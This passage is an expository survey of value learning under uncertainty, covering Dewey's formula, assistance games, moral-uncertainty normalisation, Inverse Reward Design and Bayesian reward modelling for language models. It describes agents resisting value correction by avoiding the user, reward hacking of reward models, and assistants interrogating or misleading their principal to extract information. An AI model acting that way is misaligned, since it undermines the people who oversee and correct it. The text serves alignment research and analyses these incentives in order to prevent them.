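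Armstrong calls the second version of the error "naïve Cake or Death", after a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that the right thing to do is to bake people cakes or to kill them. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is correct. If it doesn't ask, it causes the three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability. If it judges these outcomes by its present, evenly split values, they are worth 0.5 and 1.5, or 1 on average, so it prefers not to ask. If it judges them by the values it would hold after each answer, they are worth 1 and 3, or 2 on average, so it asks. Armstrong says the error is obvious in the toy model but easy to commit without realising it. In general, it makes an agent resist changes to its values.

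### Dewey's formula for a pool of utility functions

The idea of scoring each future by the beliefs that belong to it goes back to Dewey. The agent in *Learning What to Value* has a pool of possible utility functions, each of which assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. Writing h for a complete history and u for a utility function, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

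Σ_h P₁(h | past, a) × Σ_u P₂(u | h) × u(h).

P₁ is the agent's prediction of how its history will continue if it takes action a. P₂ is the probability that u is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains that the agent weights each possible future by how likely its action is to lead to it and by the distribution over utility functions that would hold in that future.

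To get from this formula to Algorithm 4, let each θ stand for the utility function that sums R(sᵢ; θ) along the history. The inner sum is then the total of the subjective expected rewards U(sᵢ | h). Algorithm 4 compares whole policies, while Dewey's agent compares single actions and uses P₁ to predict its own later actions. If P₁ predicts those actions correctly, these are two ways of organising the same search.

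The more important difference is that Dewey's formula contains two probability distributions that need not agree. The designer could choose any rule P₂ for which histories count as evidence for which utility function. In Algorithm 4, both distributions come from one prior and one likelihood. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also uses two distributions, one over states and observed rewards and one over utility functions. A chess program of this kind might use the rewards it observes to learn which board positions are worth reaching.

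Armstrong shows what can go wrong when the distributions disagree. Suppose the cake-or-death agent uses a formula like Dewey's, so it judges each future by the values it would hold there. It has deduced from earlier observations that if it asks, the answer will certainly be "cake", but its values stay at 50–50 until it asks. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, still worth 1.5, so the agent chooses not to ask. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would instead sacrifice some utility to get the answer.

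A Bayesian agent with a single joint model cannot be in this position. If it is certain that a truthful principal will say "cake", it already believes that cake is right. Its current probability for any hypothesis equals the average of the probabilities it might hold after the next observation, which is called conservation of expected evidence. The agent can therefore expect to change its mind, but it cannot know in advance in which direction. In the 90% example above, 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14 equals the prior of 0.6, up to rounding.

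Armstrong shows that it isn't enough to impose this principle on the probabilities of the utility functions alone. Suppose an agent is unsure whether it should make cakes or deaths. It can make three of whichever is easier or one of the harder, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. If each is equally likely to be right, it plans to make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. But it expects that if it asks, a reliable source will say the harder one is right. It would then make one of those, for a value of 1, so it prefers not to ask. Because the situation treats cakes and deaths symmetrically, the average probability of each being right stays at 0.5 whether or not the agent asks, but asking changes how rightness correlates with difficulty. Armstrong therefore requires the principle to hold conditional on every fact, but doubts that this is workable, because the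 condition may be too strong and it is unclear how to build an agent that meets it.

Algorithm 4 computes all the beliefs from one joint distribution in which θ* is fixed before the agent acts, so it imposes no separate condition on them. If the agent expects a reliable source to favour the harder option, its beliefs about what is right would already reflect this, and it would gain nothing by not asking.

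### When the mean is enough

Computing a posterior for every simulated history is a lot of work, but the agent can skip it in one situation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies this situation in a two-stage game in which a human acts first while a robot watches, and the robot then acts alone. In the second stage, the robot's best policy is the one that maximises reward under the mean θ of its posterior (Theorem 2), because the robot will receive no more data about θ and so has no future belief to consider.

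The theorem extends a result by Ramachandran and Amir, whose proof takes only a few lines. For a fixed policy π, let w(s) be the number of times the agent can expect to visit state s, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy under a reward function R is then

V(π, R) = Σ_s w(s) × R(s).

The weights w(s) depend on the policy and the transition probabilities, but not on R. Averaging over the posterior therefore changes only the rewards:

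E[V(π, R)] = Σ_s w(s) × E[R(s)].

The subjective expected reward of a policy π is its value under the mean reward function, so the policy that is best for the mean reward function is also best on average over the posterior. That policy also has the smallest expected shortfall compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge of the reward function.

The proof fails if the agent expects data that it will act on. The agent's visits to states then depend on what the principal says, which depends on θ*, so the weights can no longer be moved outside the average. The same dependence produced the covariance in the frozen calculation. Without further data, the covariance is zero and the current estimate gives the right score. In the thread that michaelcohen (2023) started, Rohin Shah made the general point that having a distribution over reward functions instead of a known one matters only while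 there is still information to gain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. Making p paperclips and q staples gives a reward of θp + (1 − θ)q. The human can make two items in any combination. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

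The robot starts with a uniform prior on θ. It knows that the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is higher. It sees the human make two staples. Its posterior is now uniform on the range from 0 up to 1/3, which has a mean of 1/6, and it acts as though θ were 1/6:

| Robot's choice | Expected reward at θ = 1/6 |
|---|---|
| 90 staples | 5/6 × 90 = 75 |
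| 50 of each | 1/6 × 50 + 5/6 × 50 = 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 1/6 × 90 = 15 |

The robot makes 90 staples. It doesn't need to average over θ here, because staples are the best choice for every θ that remains possible. Even at θ = 1/3, they are worth 60, while the mixture is worth 50.

Had the human made one of each, the mean would be 1/2. The robot would then make 50 of each, for an expected reward of 50 rather than the 45 from either other choice. But staples would be better if θ is below 4/9, and paperclips if θ is above 5/9. If the robot could learn θ exactly before acting, its expected reward would be about 53.3. Theorem 2 gives the right choice when no such opportunity exists. If the robot could ask the human about θ first, planning with only the mean would assign the answer no value, although a truthful and exact answer would raise the expected reward by about 3.3. After the two staples,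 the same answer would not raise the expected reward.

The mean θ can stand in for the mean reward function here because the reward is a linear function of θ. If the reward for a paperclip were θ², its average over the range from 0 to 1/3 would be 1/27, but substituting the mean θ of 1/6 would give 1/36. When the reward is not linear in θ, the agent has to average the rewards themselves, as Ramachandran and Amir do. The theorem assumes that the agent should maximise expected reward, which leaves open whether an average is a good guide when the hypotheses conflict sharply.

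### The cost of planning to learn

A direct learning agent may choose different actions in the same state, depending on what it has learnt, so its plan must cover its possible beliefs as well as the states.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot in their game doesn't have to remember the entire history, because it can base an optimal policy on just the current state and its current belief about θ. To show this, they treat θ as a part of the state that never changes and that the robot cannot see. The problem then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model for an agent that sees only part of its situation. The number of hidden states is the number of ordinary states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ.

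The number of possible beliefs grows much faster. With two hypotheses, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, but with ten, even if probabilities are rounded to whole percentages, there are more than four trillion possible beliefs for every state of the grid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reduced problem potentially "very challenging", although it is far easier than the general problem of planning for two players who each have private information.

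Trying out every policy, as Algorithm 4 does in principle, is worse still. Suppose an agent has five possible actions at each of ten steps, and the only thing it can't predict is a yes-or-no signal from the principal after each action. If the reward function were known, the agent could ignore the signals and choose among 5¹⁰ action sequences, about ten million. To plan for learning, it needs an action for every series of signals it might have received, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decisions. The number of policies is then 5¹⁰²³, which has 716 digits. Evaluating each policy also requires posteriors on simulated histories, and even one posterior can take a lot of computation.

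The value of one question can also depend on the chance to ask another. Suppose the agent can repeatedly question the principal who is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and each question reduces its reward by 0.1. If the first answer is "rocks", moving the rock at once is worth 0.71. Asking exactly one more question and then acting is worth 0.70, so an agent that looked only one question ahead would move the rock. But a contradictory second answer would return the agent to its original 60–40 belief, where asking again is worth far more than acting. Taking this into account raises the value of asking the second question to 0.82. The best policy is to move the diamond as soon as "diamonds" answers lead by one, and the rock only when "rocks" answers lead by two. This policy is worth 0.74 at the start, compared with 0.7 for a single question.

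The LessWrong post *value loading*, whose formula drew on a draft of Dewey's paper, compares this kind of calculation to chess, where a move's value depends on the moves that follow. The recursion ends, but it may add another exponential explosion to the calculation. The post suggests that the agent may have to rely on probabilistic guesses about its own future behaviour.

Approximate methods for assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, face this problem directly. *AssistanceZero* (2025) is designed to solve such games at scale while keeping the assistant's incentive to interact with the user to resolve its uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the human sees the state of the world but the assistant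 sees only the human's actions. It measures success by "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward the pair collects and the total that the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have collected.

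## Averaging over reward functions and acting cautiously

A direct learning agent picks its policy using Algorithm 4, which scores each state by its average reward over the hypotheses about θ*. This average makes sense only if rewards are in the same units under every hypothesis. It also treats a guaranteed reward of 0 the same as an even chance of +100 or −100, which many people would reject if the −100 stood for a disaster.

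### Reward scales across hypotheses

Rescaling a hypothesis's rewards changes how much that hypothesis counts in the average, but not which policy is best under that hypothesis alone. In the earlier example, the agent gives probability 0.6 to the principal wanting diamonds and 0.4 to the principal wanting rocks, with a reward of +1 for the right object and −1 for the wrong one.

| Action | Original rewards | Rocks hypothesis multiplied by 10 |
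|---|---|---|
| Deliver diamonds | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 |
| Deliver rocks | −0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2 | −0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 3.4 |

After the rescaling the agent delivers rocks, although it still thinks the principal probably wants diamonds. Any factor above 1.5 has this effect.

The units of reward are not always arbitrary, although optimal behaviour alone does not reveal the scale. When the agent in that example could ask a question, asking reduced the reward by 0.1 under either hypothesis, and this shared penalty puts the two reward functions on a common scale. With rewards of ±1, getting the right object instead of the wrong one is worth 20 questions to the principal. With rewards of ±10 and the same penalty, it is worth 200. The principal's patience with questions could help to settle which of these is true. The designer still has to assume that a question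 bothers the principal equally whether the principal wants diamonds or rocks.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) proposed using money as an anchor for people who are unsure about ethics, so that one dollar is worth the same under every moral theory. This gives strange answers when dollars have almost no value under a theory, because everything else that matters under that theory then gets an enormous number. A broad basket of resources would be a safer anchor. The commenter eventually concluded that the approach was sane for value learning but not for moral uncertainty.

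### Normalisation rules from moral philosophy

Philosophers have studied the problem of units because someone who is unsure which moral theory is right may also want to average over theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) gives the example of someone unsure whether to maximise average or total wellbeing. If the two theories are scaled to agree on how much is at stake in a world with one inhabitant, the total view decides almost everything in a world of billions, even if the person thinks it much less likely to be right. If they are scaled to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view does instead.

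A statistical normalisation rescales each theory until some statistic of its values, taken over the available options, is the same for all theories. Six such rules have been in contention:

| Rule | What it makes equal | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Best option minus worst | Ignores how the options between the extremes are spread |
| Max–mean | Best minus average | Favours theories with a few terrible options over their mirror images |
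| Mean–min | Average minus worst | Favours theories with a few wonderful options over their mirror images |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | Changes when someone adds a copy of an existing option |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two random options | Changes when someone adds a copy of an existing option |
| Median deviation | Average distance from the median option | Depends on a less natural measure of spread |

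MacAskill and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories a person finds equally likely should have equal influence on what the person does. They reject the range rule with the case of Sophie, who has 1% belief in an absolute ban on lying and 99% belief in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Equalising the ranges makes one lie as serious as the difference between those extremes, so the rule forbids Sophie from lying to a murderer at the door to save her family. It would forbid this even if her belief in the ban were 0.000001%.

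The paper's main argument for variance is geometric. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on any choice, so one can write each theory as a list of values and measure its influence by the distance to the nearest list whose values are all the same. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence then means equal variance. But measuring distance by adding up the gaps between corresponding values supports the median rule instead, and taking only the largest gap supports the range rule. The choice of rule therefore depends on the choice of distance, and the paper prefers variance only tentatively.

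Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, found that the range rule had the best formal properties. Unlike the variance rule, it is unaffected by adding a duplicate policy or by letting the agent tell two situations apart by something irrelevant, such as the colour of the light from a distant star. Armstrong still finds max–mean the most intuitively appealing rule, since an agent's job is to move the outcome from what a random policy would achieve to the best one available.

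With only two options, all six rules undo the factor of 10 and return the agent to 0.2 for diamonds. Adding a third option can make the agent choose rocks instead. Suppose the agent could also smash the diamond, which is worth −5 if the principal wants diamonds and −1 if the principal wants rocks. Smashing it is not the best option under either hypothesis. But the range of the diamonds hypothesis is now 6, while the range of the rocks hypothesis is still 2, so equalising the ranges divides the diamond rewards by 3. Delivering diamonds then scores 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2 and delivering rocks scores +0.2. The agent also switches to rocks under the other five rules. Armstrong notes that every normalisation has this kind of dependence if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one theory determine the outcome.

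A designer also has to decide which options to include in the statistic. Normalising separately for each decision treats every decision as equally important under every theory, and it can produce cycles in which the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. MacAskill and colleagues would instead normalise once across all the decisions the person might face, weighted by the person's initial beliefs. Weighting by current beliefs would change the units as the person learns, which could lead a direct learning agent to undo its own earlier work.

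Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built two of these ideas into learning agents and tested them in gridworld versions of the trolley problem, where the agent can redirect a runaway trolley from several people onto one. In "Nash voting", each theory has an equal budget of votes to cast over the episode, and the agent weights each vote by the theory's probability. When there was only one decision to make, the theories voted tactically and never reached a compromise, so the more probable theory always won, however many people were on the track.

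Their other method, variance voting, picks the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the probability of theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total value that the theory expects after action a, μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ is the typical spread of Qᵢ. This method took account of the stakes and found compromises, but it had the same weakness as the example of the smashed diamond. When the agent gained the ability to trigger a "doomsday", which no theory wanted, it often stopped redirecting the trolley and let it hit the larger group. The probabilities Cᵢ stay fixed throughout, so these agents do not learn which theory is right.

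### Risk-neutral and cautious rules

Even when the units are settled, a designer may not want the agent to act on a bare average. A worst-case rule picks the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable hypothesis. A lower-confidence-bound rule subtracts a multiple λ of the standard deviation across hypotheses from the mean. In the original example, with "do nothing" as an extra choice worth 0, the rules compare as follows:

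| Policy | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 0.2 | −1 | −0.78 |
| Deliver the rock | −0.2 | −1 | −1.18 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow a truthful answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the agent can't ask, it delivers the diamond under the mean and does nothing under the cautious rules. Under the worst-case rule, it does nothing even at 99.9% confidence in diamonds, because that rule uses probabilities only to decide which hypotheses to consider. Under the lower bound with λ = 1, the agent can act once its confidence passes about 85%. If the agent can ask, it does so under all three rules, since a truthful answer removes the spread.

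Cautious rules also depend on the zero point of each hypothesis, which does not affect how the mean ranks actions. Adding 3 to every reward under the rocks hypothesis, including the reward for doing nothing, changes no preference within that hypothesis, and the mean still favours the diamond over doing nothing by 0.2. But the worst case for the diamond is now 1 and the worst case for doing nothing is still 0, so the worst-case rule switches to the diamond. A designer who wants caution therefore has to choose a zero point for each hypothesis as well as a scale.

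If the posterior is correct, an option's mean reward under it is the intended reward the agent should expect, and choosing by any other rule gives up some of that expected reward. The reward function can already assign very low values to disasters, so a principal's fear of them is not a reason to abandon the mean. A stronger reason for caution is that the posterior may be wrong, or that the agent may have only a rough estimate instead of a posterior. An agent that searches thousands of options for the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Correct posterior means avoid this problem because they are right on average whichever option the agent picks.

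### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) was an early attempt to combine Bayesian reward inference with caution. It treats the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about the intended one. This evidence is good for the situations the designer had in mind when writing the function, but poor for others.

Their likelihood assumes that a designer tends to write a proxy reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

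P(proxy | θ*) ∝ exp(β × expected intended reward, in training, of a robot that follows the proxy).

A large β means that the designer rarely writes a bad proxy. If the training environment contains no lava, a proxy that ignores lava produces the same behaviour there whether the designer would hate lava or love it, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior on lava stays at the prior. If the prior treats rewards of −10 and +10 as equally likely, the mean is 0, and a robot that plans with the mean will drive through lava whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a worst-case rule instead, because their robot has no chance to ask before it plans and averaging would discard the uncertainty.

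"Inverse Reward Design" tested this approach in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that took the proxy reward literally could enter the lava. A robot that inferred a posterior over reward functions and planned for the worst case reliably avoided the lava in these simple problems.

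A harder version gave the robot 50 numerical features per square and no lava indicator. The proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The results were about as good as in the simple versions when the designer fitted the proxy directly to the raw features. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and could easily mistake a lava square for the target.

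The planning rule required several choices that the posterior did not determine. Taking the worst case separately at every time step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. The per-step method lets the robot assume one reward function at one step and an incompatible one at the next, but it needs fewer samples from the posterior because no single sample has to contain the worst value for every terrain. The robot also needed a zero point for reward, and the average features of its training behaviour worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the posterior well.

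### Uncertain rewards for language models

Developers of language models face the lava problem in another form. They usually train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, but the language model can still learn to give unusual answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

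Treating the reward of an answer as a random variable does not by itself make the language model cautious, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show. Let τ be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. With a known reward r, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), up to rescaling. One Bayesian treatment reads exp(r/τ) as the probability that the answer is "optimal" and averages it over the uncertainty about r. The result is the same as training on a known reward of

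τ log E[exp(r/τ)].

The exponential curve gets steeper as r grows, so a high reward adds more than an equally likely low one takes away. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2τ). With τ = 0.5, an answer whose reward is certain to be 1 counts as 1, while an answer with mean 1 and variance 1 counts as 2. The language model would therefore favor the answers whose rewards are most uncertain.

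The inflation comes from averaging exp(r/τ) instead of r, not from Bayes' rule. A direct learning agent with the same penalty averages r, so both answers would count as 1.

Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious version by imagining an adversary who can shift the distribution of r towards low values but is penalized for departing from the original. The effective reward becomes −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)], or μ − σ²/(2τ) when r is normally distributed, which gives the uncertain answer a value of 0. The formula approaches the mean as τ grows and the worst case as τ shrinks, so it includes the usual rules for combining several reward models. The variance is hard to estimate in practice, and with five reward models the typical error is about 71% of the true value.

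Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a lower bound experimentally. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model scores them to pick one. Yu, Wu and Block subtracted a penalty from each score before the pick. To get the penalty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and used its prediction error as a sign of how unusual an answer is. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of correct picks at the best N and then at N = 512.

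| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Without the penalty, choosing from more answers eventually made the picks worse, and almost always wrong on BIG-Bench Hard. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K answers but still helped on the other tests, where ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer worked best. The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, which is a rough stand-in for the spread of a posterior over reward functions.

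Caution can also come from the prior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a set of non-negative factors and scores it by their weighted sum, using the same weights for all answers. Its priors push most factors and weights towards zero, so each score depends on only a few. A model with 2 billion parameters, trained this way on 40,000 comparisons, predicted people's preferences correctly in 74.2% of held-out comparisons, compared with 68.8% for a standard reward model. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the figures were 83.6% and 70.3%.

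On a test where the worse answers had been made longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. The researchers then used a larger version to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the trained model in 51% of their judgements and the original in 31%, and the rest were ties.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, come closer to keeping a posterior over reward functions. They train several reward models to predict whether a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer, and weight each model by how well it fits held-out data. They then multiply each weight by exp(−r/c), where r is the model's prediction and c is a constant, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. If two equally weighted models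 predict 0.9 and 0.5, this adjustment with c = 0.2 lowers their average from 0.7 to 0.55. The adjustment has the form of a Bayesian update but is not based on an observation. It is meant to correct a known bias, which arises because the training data come from a strong language model and a weaker one will finish fewer of the same solutions correctly.

All these methods depend on good estimates of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of producing them and found that the size of the reward model and the model it was initialized from mattered most. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models and could have done better by starting from models already tuned to score answers.

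These systems differ from a direct learning agent in how they treat future evidence. Most of them estimate the reward model once and then optimise against it, so a language model in training gains nothing by asking a question first. *RewardUQ* also describes systems that use uncertainty to decide which comparisons to request from people, but a separate procedure selects these comparisons to improve the reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a reward model that adapts to new examples of someone's preferences without retraining. More examples raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%. The model updates on the evidence it receives, but it doesn't choose actions to obtain more evidence.

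## What a direct learning agent wants from the principal's data

A direct learning agent chooses its actions partly for the evidence they will bring. That evidence comes from the principal, so it matters how the agent has reason to treat the principal to get it.

Everitt and Hutter address this in a result they call Claim 4. It concerns the agent's instrumental goals, which are the things it brings about because they lead to more of what it maximises. Nothing the agent does has any effect on θ*. But it can affect the data, for example by rewording a question, staying out of the principal's way or forging a message. Claim 4 is that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about θ*, provided that three assumptions hold:

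- The data are private to the agent, so they affect the world only through what the agent does in response.
- The data carry no information about how the environment behaves. They are evidence about θ* and nothing else.
- The reward does not depend on the data. A state is worth the same whatever the principal said about it.

### The argument from the diagram

In the causal influence diagram for direct learning, each action has arrows to the next state and the next piece of data. The parameter θ* has arrows to the data and to the rewards. A dotted arrow runs from each piece of data to the agent's later actions.

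The data therefore lie on a path from a decision to a reward:

first action → data → second action → next state → reward

This means the agent may have a reason to influence the data. Privacy rules out an arrow from the data to a later state, and the assumption about rewards rules out an arrow from the data to a reward, so every path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's own actions. The agent already controls those actions, so it does not need to change the data to change them. Better data can only help it choose better actions, and only if it learns something relevant to the reward from them that it does not already know. Under the remaining assumption, the only such thing is θ*.

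*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this argument for diagrams with a single decision. The paper distinguishes incentives "for control" from incentives "for better information". In its example, a system recommends how many calories someone should eat, using a step count as a rough measure of physical activity. The system has an incentive for control over physical activity because more activity directly improves fitness. It would also benefit from better firmware in the step counter, but only because a more accurate count would improve its recommendation, so this is an incentive for better information.

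Under Claim 4, the agent has no incentive to forge evidence. The agent that is 60% sure the principal wants diamonds learns nothing from faking the principal's answer if its likelihood accounts for the faking, so its expected reward stays at 0.2. A truthful answer would raise it to 0.9.

### When an assumption fails

The data isn't private if anyone other than the agent acts on it. Suppose the principal rates each delivery out of five stars, and a maintenance crew gives fresh batteries to the robots with the best ratings. Fresh batteries let the agent deliver more of whatever the principal wants, so it has a reason besides learning to seek high ratings, and it might hide a misplaced rock to get them.

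Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem in question-answering systems. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for correct answers can benefit from this. Stuart Armstrong's remedy is to choose at random, for each question, whether to let people read the answer or reward the system for it, but never both. In the ratings example, the designer could restore privacy by hiding the stars from the maintenance crew.

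The data can also reveal facts about the environment. Suppose the agent is already certain that the principal hates rocks in the goal area, but doesn't know the building well. It pushes a rock in, the principal rushes over through a side door, and the agent learns of a shortcut. The agent has provoked the principal for information unrelated to θ*. The principal's wishes may also affect the environment directly. If a principal who likes diamonds tends to order more of them, the agent may investigate those wishes to predict the next shipment.

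A designer can easily break the assumption about rewards by accident, for example by adding a bonus of 0.5 each time the principal says "well done", hoping to make the agent more attentive. Delivering the diamond earns 1, but getting the principal to say "well done" thirty times earns 15, even if the agent learns nothing from it. The agent then has an incentive to control what the principal says, and Claim 4 no longer applies.

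Everitt and Hutter accept that real situations may not fully satisfy the assumptions. They consider the assumptions useful mainly as a checklist, because they are easy to overlook without a causal diagram.

### Comparison with agents that use their current reward function

Another way to prevent reward tampering is to have the agent judge simulated futures by its current implemented reward function. Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF (reward function) optimization and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. As with the frozen estimate described earlier, the result depends heavily on whether the agent foresees how later changes will alter its behaviour.

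The difference shows up in the version of rocks and diamonds where the implemented function starts out rewarding rocks and a visit to the user corrects it:

| Agent | Behaviour towards the user | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its current reward function and foresees changes | Avoids the user | Rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores future changes | Neither avoids nor seeks the user | Diamonds |
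| Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The agent that foresees changes can predict that meeting the user would make it stop gathering rocks. That would be a loss under its current reward function, so it walks around the user. It leaves the reward tiles alone for the same reason.

The agent that ignores changes to its reward function makes plans as if it will keep gathering rocks whatever happens, so it has no reason to avoid the user. In this grid, the user's tile is directly below the agent's starting point and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the agent crosses the user's tile on its way to the rocks, which corrects its reward function. If the user were in a distant corner, this agent would not make the detour and would gather rocks.

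A direct learning agent would make the detour if it knew that the user's information was trustworthy. If the designers added a source that the agent knew to be unreliable, that source would not change the agent's estimate of θ*. Everitt and Hutter also expect direct learning agents to be more careful about side effects, since these agents can plan for several reward functions that might be right. However, a direct learning agent ignores a correction it judges to be uninformative, and a faulty likelihood can make it misjudge a good correction.

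They suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn about θ* directly but plan as if nobody will ever change its learning rule. It would then have no reason to resist such a change. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the rule with one that always returns the current implemented reward function.

### Getting information by unwelcome means

Everitt and Hutter regard Claim 4 as somewhat weaker than their result for the agent that ignores changes. That agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function is private and depends only on the state. A direct learning agent still has a reason to seek information. This is usually desirable because it leads the agent to ask questions, but it could also lead the agent to forcefully interrogate the principal.

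The main restraint on the agent is its own estimate of what the principal wants, which can include not being interrogated. In the earlier example, a polite question reduces the reward by 0.1 and gets the right answer 90% of the time, so asking once is worth 0.7. If an interrogation always gets the truth, it is worth 1 − h, where h is the harm to the principal, averaged over the posterior. The agent will then interrogate only if h is below 0.3. If it can repeat the polite question, which raises the value of asking to 0.74, h has to be below 0.26. For an agent that assigns 95% probability to a harm of 10 and 5% to no harm, h is 9.5, so it asks politely.

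This restraint fails if the agent's hypotheses leave out the harm. If every θ it considers counts only diamonds and rocks, h is zero and the agent interrogates. More data cannot correct this, because no hypothesis in the set penalizes interrogation.

Higher stakes make a wrong estimate of the harm more dangerous. Suppose the answer determines what to do with 100 objects instead of one, and the agent can ask politely only once. Asking politely is worth 79.9, while interrogation, with an estimated harm h of 9.5, is worth 90.5. The principal is better off with interrogation if that estimate is right, but if the true harm is 50, the agent has made a serious mistake. If the agent can instead ask politely three times and the errors are independent, following the majority answer is worth 94.1, so the agent no longer prefers interrogation.

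People under pressure may say whatever will make the questioning stop. If forced answers are right no more often than answers to polite questions, interrogation has no advantage. But the agent can take this into account only if its likelihood treats the two kinds of answer differently.

The LessWrong page *updated deference* describes a more hopeful case, in which the agent's prior would reliably lead it to the right goal. People could then probably make the agent cautious just by telling it true facts, such as that the world is fragile and that another month of learning would help. If the prior leads to the wrong goal, people can't rely on the same facts to make it cautious.

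*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant that fully shares a human's goals can have a reason to mislead that human in order to learn. In the paper's example, a human picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later picks a computer for another job. The human cares a lot about whether a computer is optimised for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of the ordinary processor. Both computers on offer are optimised for ordinary processors, so the human's choice would reveal only the preferred brand. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, the choice instead reveals which type of computer the human prefers, which the assistant needs to know for the later job.

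Suppose the right type of computer is worth 10 and the right brand is worth 1, and the assistant starts with even odds on the type. The trick loses at most 1 now and gains 5 on average later. It makes the human's choice more informative about θ*, which is the only goal consistent with Claim 4.

The incentive depends on the human simply choosing whichever computer looks better. Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant doesn't need the trick if it and the human can exchange messages freely. They caution that real communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants may misunderstand each other. Asking about every decision might be too cumbersome for an assistant that has many to make.

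### Choosing what to ask

An agent has less to gain from unwelcome methods of gathering data if it can ask useful questions that take little effort to answer. Active learning researchers study how to choose such questions. Many of their methods pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits.

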